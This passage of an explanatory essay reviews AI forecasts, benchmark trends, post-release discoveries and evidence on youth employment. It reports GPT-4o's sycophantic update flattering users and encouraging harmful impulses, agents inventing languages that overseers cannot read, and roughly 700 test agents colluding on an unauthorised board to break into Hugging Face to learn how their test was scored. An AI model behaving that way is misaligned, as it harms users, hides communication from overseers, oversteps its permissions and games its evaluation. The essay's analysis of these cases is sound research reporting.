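Some well-known forecasts did overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate all programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in February 2026 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*) and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a development the scenario placed a year after publication would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16.

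The average hides errors in both directions:

- **Software repair.** The scenario had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, up from 72% when the authors wrote.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Company value.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025. The scenario had companies reaching that value in June.
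- **Time horizons.** METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' intended curve, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The authors averaged the February results by category, which they thought was fairer, although averaging over every prediction separately would have given them a higher mark, 75%. Even though events moved at three-quarters of the scenario's speed, it is still a better forecast than most of those in Todd's table, especially since it described the single course of events the authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median expectation.

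Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. Respondents to a survey cited by Lifland and Kokotajlo overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the actual score was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The two predictions don't have to go together, since someone can expect rapid gains on tests but doubt that the tests measure much.

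Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) concludes that the scenario's technical forecasts held up, but most of its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture didn't. It correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves while working and later become agents. Nardo thinks people who extended technical trends had an advantage, but will lose it as politics and the economy have more influence on what happens with AI.

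Sceptics have made large errors too. Dan Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, examined the record of a widely cited critic of the AI industry. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were pushing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Revenue at all three has grown every year since:

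| Company | Revenue in 2023 | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | 18% |

Luu also faults the reasoning. Zitron cited an outside company's estimate of Facebook's traffic as evidence of Meta's decline, but Meta's own figures show no such fall. Luu doesn't work at an AI company, has only small investments in the field, and had earlier published an unflattering review of predictions by technology enthusiasts. But this example concerns three companies' finances, and a sceptic could be wrong about Meta's revenue and still be right that language models are unreliable.

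### Extending a trend

A simpler approach is to measure models released over several years, find a scale on which the results lie close to a straight line, and extend the line. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that ordinary test scores are bad for this because nobody can easily say how much harder one test is than another.

METR measures tasks by how long they take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records their times. Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

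A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish much faster, so it doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, as people often assume. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a model doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task, which is another common misreading. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

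Time horizons have grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months up to 2024 and about every four months since. Over two years, a horizon grows 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates the new pace at about tenfold a year and predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending.

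Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead put all models and tests on one scale. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise. As in the hinted scaling laws, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores together, so two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common.

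The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Suppose that a new benchmark has an α of 4 and that the best model starts 0.75 units below its difficulty. With the same progress every year, the scores would be:

| Years after release | Capability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | 5% |
| 1 | −0.20 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 80% |
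| 3 | 0.90 | 97% |

Someone who saw only the scores would think that progress had sped up and then nearly stopped. Todd admits missing this. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds a few points a year will predict scores that are far too low.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on past data by extending the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low. That is a good result, because they deliberately chose the hardest starting point, just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and every model that later set a new record was a reasoning model.

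They also found a break in the trend in April 2024, when progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecast that extended the older trend for a year from then would have fallen about six months behind actual progress, measured at the new pace. METR's horizons sped up at about the same time. But when Ho and colleagues ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, so the agreement with METR is stronger evidence than their result alone.

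Small differences in the slope add up over longer periods. Ho and colleagues extrapolate the trend to October 2028 and get a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval assumes the trend won't change again.

### Why the yardsticks weaken

Extrapolating a trend only works while the measurements stay comparable, and several problems are making them less comparable. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning scores get so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish better models. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months.

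METR is also running out of tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more could raise a model's result noticeably. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

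Adding harder tasks helps, but it also changes the measure. In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a new version of its test and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared results for seven models on both versions. The slope between the two on a logarithmic scale was 1.21, whereas it would have been 1 if the new version had changed every horizon by the same factor. A tenfold improvement on the old version therefore became about sixteenfold on the new one, so some of the apparent speed-up could come from the new test. The slope is uncertain because it is based on only seven models, and its 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39.

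Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data couldn't support the analysis. Of 62 systems, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Companies had kept the compute secret for most of the closed models, including every one from 2026, and METR had measured none of the 35 models whose parameters anyone can download. METR also supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit (73%), so an error in its tasks or methods could affect all 52. Costa chose the systems to allow a comparison of compute with ability, which explains part of this concentration, but outsiders still have few independent checks.

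In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly but also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

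A day later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI to argue that these trends badly overstate what models can do in real work. Extending METR's measure to September 2026 with the capability index gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the horizon for real research tasks at OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. Comparing the same models reduces the gap to 33-fold.

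Naam acknowledges objections, including that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone and that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of those in the data. METR had also warned that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work and that models do worse on messy tasks. A forecaster could therefore have been right about METR's measure but wrong about how much work a company could hand over to models. Naam's data are better evidence that these two things differ than that METR's trend is wrong.

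### Did people miss a break, the speed, or mathematics?

The acceleration of 2024 surprised anyone who had extended the earlier trend. But most of the forecasts Todd scored were made in 2025 or later, when people could already see the faster pace and had to guess whether it would last. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The panel's answers on time horizons look even more cautious. A time horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 would grow to 3.4 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every seven months, which matches the median expert's forecast. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours, close to Todd's prediction of 6 hours. The experts' mistake was mostly in underestimating how fast time horizons would grow. They may have reached their number some other way, but it matches a return to the pace from before 2024.

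A second break may have come in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that abilities have recently advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI helping with AI research. Outsiders can't properly check this, because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

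Progress in mathematics was a different kind of surprise. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. The result was surprising partly because FrontierMath scores rose faster than Todd expected, which is again a mistake about speed. Todd had also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, and no benchmark trend measured that gap.

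A plausible reason mathematics advanced so early is that computers can check many mathematical answers automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easier than in fields where success is vague or slow to confirm. But programming has the same advantage, and scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than forecasters expected. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who were right about mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus used the phrase "pure fantasy" to describe Schmidt's July 2025 prediction that AI would soon solve such problems.

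## What is discovered only once a model is in wide use?

The forecasts so far were about scores on existing tests. Once a model is released, people can type anything into it, and developers can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs in advance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

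Developers can test only a sample of the conversations a model will have, so they usually find common failures but are likely to miss rare ones. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. A team that tries 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation a week, the same failure would happen about 500 times a week.

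Testers also deliberately look for problems, but they can only look for those they can imagine. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that people can train a released model further on new data, which can give it abilities the original developer never tested.

Tools have a similar effect. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which other researchers connected GPT-4 to the web and a laboratory robot. Given a short instruction, such as to make ibuprofen, the system could look up a procedure and write the code to run the equipment, which a test of GPT-4 as a chatbot would not have covered.

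### Getting more out of a finished model

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The best-known example is step-by-step prompting, which improved models' maths without further training. In 2022, Jason Wei and others put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the benefit of such discoveries in terms of training compute. They took a model's score with the new technique, estimated how much compute a model would need to reach that score without it, and divided this by the compute actually used. The result is the "compute-equivalent gain". For example, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM on school maths more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the technique was equivalent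 to about nine times the compute.

Most of the techniques studied helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. The table lists a few of these techniques.

| Technique | Where it helped | Equivalent increase in training compute | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Many reasoning tests | Over 9 times | 10 times |
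| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, maths and dates | Over 20 times | Same |
| A trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | Maths | Over 26 times | 200 times |
| An agent that tests and revises its own programs | Programming | Over 10 times | About 80 times |
| Training on human examples and ratings | Following instructions | Over 3,900 times | Same |

These gains are narrower than those from more compute. The model with tools got no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Step-by-step prompting also helped less on newer models. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and based their figures on published results, so they had little confidence in any single number. They also couldn't estimate the gains on tasks that the model alone can't do at all, such as running laboratory equipment, and these may be the most important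 tasks.

Ivanov estimated more recently, in 2026, that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss. That figure also includes gains from training that developers do before release, so it doesn't show how much users discover afterwards.

Any extra training the techniques required usually cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, which took about $50 million of compute to train, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many people other than the developer can afford this, including some with bad intentions.

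A developer can therefore expect somebody to improve its model after release, without knowing who or how. Davidson and colleagues recommend keeping a "safety buffer" by introducing safeguards while a model still tests somewhat below the level considered dangerous. This seems sensible, but the right size for the buffer is hard to work out, because people can combine techniques for improving a model and nobody knows how large the combined improvement would be.

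### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

Some discoveries after release concern behaviour rather than ability. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. Besides flattering people, it encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

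During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored GPT-4o's answers on several signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so rewarding thumbs-ups probably made the problem worse.

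The automatic tests before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who tested the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good results, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

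A bigger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and the training had just rewarded the model for answers that users liked. More users would only have made OpenAI more confident. OpenAI needed a test that measured something other than user approval. Unlike the one-in-a-million failure, the flattery was common enough for the public to notice within days.

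### Was the flattery foreseeable?

The sycophancy of GPT-4o was mostly foreseeable. Researchers had already measured flattery in language models, and Steinhardt had warned in 2021 that training on human ratings would reward models for misleading the people who rate them. OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made their work part of the release process.

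It would have been harder to predict that this particular update would cause trouble, since each of its changes seemed harmless by itself. OpenAI also says that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to somebody deciding whether to leave a marriage than to somebody fixing a spreadsheet, so this change in use made an old flaw more serious.

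OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a release. Nearly everything known about the decision to override its testers comes from OpenAI itself, but a company has little reason to falsely admit to this.

### One model's mistake becomes everyone's

A human adviser who flatters clients harms only those clients, but the OpenAI update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached users around the world within two days. OpenAI could withdraw it almost as fast. Researchers call heavy reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field has the same plant.

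Monoculture can do harm even without a sudden failure. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

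An invented example shows what can happen. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The rankings contain random errors, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 0.5 for the firms and 0.46 for the algorithm. The firms then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is:

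| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gets a better hire on average by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore adopt it and end up with 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 they would get if both ranked the candidates themselves. If the algorithm wrongly puts a weak candidate near the top, both firms rely on the same mistake, which a second, independent ranking might have corrected.

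Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the firms are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate.

The loss in the theorem can be small. In the example it is about half a percent, and it disappears once the algorithm puts the best candidate first about 61% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. But a small average loss can still be serious for individuals, since an applicant whom the shared algorithm wrongly ranks last cannot turn to an employer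 that ranks applicants differently.

Using different models might solve this if they are different enough. To check, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice answers from two public collections and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
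|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, switching suppliers will give less protection against these errors as models improve.

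The comparison with random guessing somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people choose the same ones too. Sometimes the test is at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

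Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, and if every firm used the same language model for the same job, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably a poor match for the job, so the 20% isn't all error.

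Shared errors also weaken testing before release, because developers often use one model to grade another. If both models make the same mistake, the grader marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

### Agents that invent their own shorthand

Developers increasingly run models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools and often work in teams. A team can develop habits that no test of a single agent would reveal. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied one such habit, inventing languages.

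GlossoGen is a closed environment in which agents talk to each other and researchers record everything. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by three of the researchers, explains the main task. An alien called a Veyru has fallen ill. One agent can see its symptoms but doesn't know the treatments, while another plays a doctor who knows the treatments but can't see the patient. They have to exchange information quickly because the alien gets worse if they take too long. They repeat the task over many rounds.

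*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes AI agents that started out communicating in plain English. In one experiment, one agent's full-sentence instruction shrank within several rounds to "@D8fB", which the other agent understood and acted on. Nobody had told the agents to use a code, and they had no reason to hide anything. People couldn't understand the new languages, which had some grammar, with parts that the agents could recombine to express new things.

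New languages appeared only when the agents were under pressure to be brief, could discuss their methods between rounds, and ran on a strong model. Once a language existed, agents running on weaker models could learn it just by seeing it in use.

The researchers built the task to encourage abbreviations, which people under time pressure also invent, so it isn't surprising that the agents invented them. The experiment is better evidence that such languages can arise than that they are common in ordinary work. However, companies pay for every token their agents write, which creates some of the same pressure to abbreviate. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) describes a separate study by the start-up Emergence, in which up to half of the agents' messages became unintelligible to people.

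This matters for safety because companies often check on agents by reading their messages. A person also can't easily take over from an agent whose notes are in a private language. Weaker models learned the languages easily, so a model that monitors the agents might learn to read them too, which could partly solve the problem.

Agents have already cooperated in harmful ways outside such experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covered about a week of activity, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored, and together they achieved things that none could have managed alone.

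## Has work been disrupted, and in the way that was forecast?

A model affects work only if it can do a task and employers use it for that task. The effect then depends on what employers do with the time it saves. Forecasters made very different assumptions about employers, so their predictions ranged from a barely measurable gain in productivity to mass unemployment.

### Which jobs could a model speed up?

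Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, tried to measure how much of each job a language model could speed up. Most of them worked at OpenAI. They used O*NET, an American database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 separately sorted the work into three categories:

- **No exposure (E0).** A model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
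- **Direct exposure (E1).** A chatbot such as ChatGPT could at least halve the time without making the result worse.
- **Exposure through other software (E2).** A chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software built on a language model could.

An occupation's main exposure score counts each E1 task fully and each E2 task as half. If a job has ten equally important tasks, with two in E1 and four in E2, its score is (2 + 0.5 × 4) / 10, or 40%.

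By this measure, about 80% of American workers had jobs with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had jobs with at least half exposed. A chatbot alone could halve the time needed for about 15% of all tasks, and with extra software it could do so for between 47% and 56%. Better-paid jobs and jobs that rely on programming and writing tended to be more exposed.

These scores do not predict job losses. If lawyers can draft a contract in half the time, a firm might employ fewer lawyers or sell more contracts, and Eloundou and colleagues didn't try to predict which or give any dates. Their raters knew language models well but often didn't know the jobs, and the human raters and GPT-4 agreed only about two-thirds of the time on the main score. Barbers got fairly high exposure scores, which suggests some individual scores are unreliable.

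### From a small gain to mass unemployment

The economist Daron Acemoglu used exposure to estimate economic growth. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, applied a short formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that companies would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested a saving of about 27% in labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the saving on each task is about 14.4%. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

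Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. Allowing for harder tasks brought the gain below 0.55% in an early draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes. The predicted rise in GDP was larger, at 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

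In Acemoglu's formula, the gain rises to about 1.6% if 47% of tasks are exposed, as Eloundou and colleagues thought possible with extra software. If companies also find it worthwhile to use AI on all of those tasks, the gain rises to 6.8%. The assumption about what companies will find profitable therefore matters more than the exposure score, and Acemoglu took his figure for it, 23%, from a study of computer vision, not language models. The formula also leaves out new products and new kinds of work.

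Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much more alarming forecast in 2025. He said AI could eliminate "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%, according to the summary in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). The word "could" makes the forecast hard to score, and the five years don't end until 2030. But it specifies which jobs, how many and by when, so people can at least compare it with events so far.

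### Young workers in the United States

The most widely discussed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. They used Eloundou and colleagues' scores to divide occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, and measured how employment changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

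Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

The often-quoted figure of 19% comes from comparing these two numbers. If young workers' employment in exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, it would have reached 110% of its starting level. Instead it was at 89%, which is 19% lower. The 19% is therefore the gap between two groups of young workers, while employment in exposed jobs fell by 11%. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025.

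Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Young people struggled mainly because firms hired fewer of them. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base pay hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

How people used AI also seemed to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people tended to hand over the whole task, and there was no similar fall where they mostly used Claude for help.

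Insee (2026), France's statistics office, describes a similar pattern in computer programming in France and the United States. The industry's output has been rising while its employment has started to fall, mainly affecting young people entering the industry.

### Could something else explain the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap, which could have other causes. Interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and the pandemic had disrupted the education of people who were just starting work. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research finding that working from home gives firms less reason to hire young people.

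To test these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then repeated the comparison after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

| Adjusted for | Growth in the most exposed occupations, compared with the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
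| Remote work | 15 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points lower |
| All three | 8 points lower |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, remote work explains little, and education explains half. After adjusting for all three, the estimate of the remaining gap is too uncertain to rule out zero.

The education result could mean that graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the smaller estimate is better. It could also mean that AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Young people's employment also fell in highly exposed occupations where few workers have degrees, such as some clerical jobs, so graduates' difficulties can't be the whole explanation.

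Another possibility is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. The estimate hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, and it fell only slightly when they left out technology firms.

They also checked whether employment in exposed jobs in general was falling back after a pandemic boom. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and were complete by late 2022, so a return to normal can't explain the other 17.

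The bigger problem is that ADP's customers are not typical of American employers. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, and could have been zero. ADP's payroll data showed a gap of 13 points over the same period. The two sources gave very similar results for professional, information and financial services, but different results for education, health and public administration. Recent changes to how the survey weights its answers may explain some of the difference. Even so, the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole American economy.

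### Denmark: the firms using AI look like the others

If chatbots are replacing junior staff, hiring should fall most at firms that use chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check this because ADP had anonymized the firms in its data, but Humlum and Vestergaard were able to in Denmark.

The researchers surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, accountants and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs up to December 2024, then compared how these changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's release. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't.

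The average effects of chatbots on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2%. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time.

Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as in the United States, but it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that firms had already begun replacing young staff with chatbots on a large scale.

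It has two important limits. The records stop at the end of 2024, and models have become much better at working alone since then. Firms that had not adopted AI may also have been hiring fewer juniors because they expected to need fewer soon. If so, employment would fall in both groups and the comparison would show no effect.

The survey also shows why a useful tool might not change working hours. Of the people who used chatbots, 85% said they spent some of the time saved on other tasks. Chatbots also created new work for some teachers, including some who had never used one, because they now had to detect homework written by AI. Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one, but too few had switched to affect average earnings.

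### France and Canada

French data extend later than the Danish data and show a large difference in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared permanent hires in more and less exposed occupations in *Generative AI*, a post that the Banque de France published in October 2026. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The difference was much smaller for older workers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires of young people a year.

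Fewer hires don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because firms have fewer posts to fill when people stay longer. Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer permanent contracts were ending too, and that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. This resembles the Danish result, though a change in the hiring of young people could be too small to show up in a firm's total.

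Remote work is hard to rule out as an explanation in France as well. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that the jobs easiest to do from home are also the easiest to automate.

Canada looks different. Statistics Canada used its labour force surveys to compare the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026. It found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people left jobs. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports these hiring rates:

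| Group | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–29, jobs with low exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Ages 15–29, jobs AI is more likely to replace | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Coding-intensive jobs | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Youth hiring fell by about a sixth in jobs with low exposure to AI but by only about a sixteenth in jobs that AI is more likely to replace. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the jobs it is more likely to replace. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author, pointed to American tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth as other possible causes. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so the later fall could be a correction for overhiring.

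The Canadian result doesn't rule out an effect from AI. The group aged 15 to 29 includes many teenagers and students, whose jobs differ from those of recent graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the monthly American household survey was too small to give reliable results for young people in particular occupations, and the Canadian survey may have the same problem. But the Canadian result is a good reason not to blame AI whenever young people struggle to find work.

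Employers' explanations aren't reliable either. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, notes that companies sometimes cite AI when they cut jobs for other reasons.

### Many people use AI, but fewer firms have seen gains

A model can affect jobs only where people use it. According to surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, close to half of American workers use AI.

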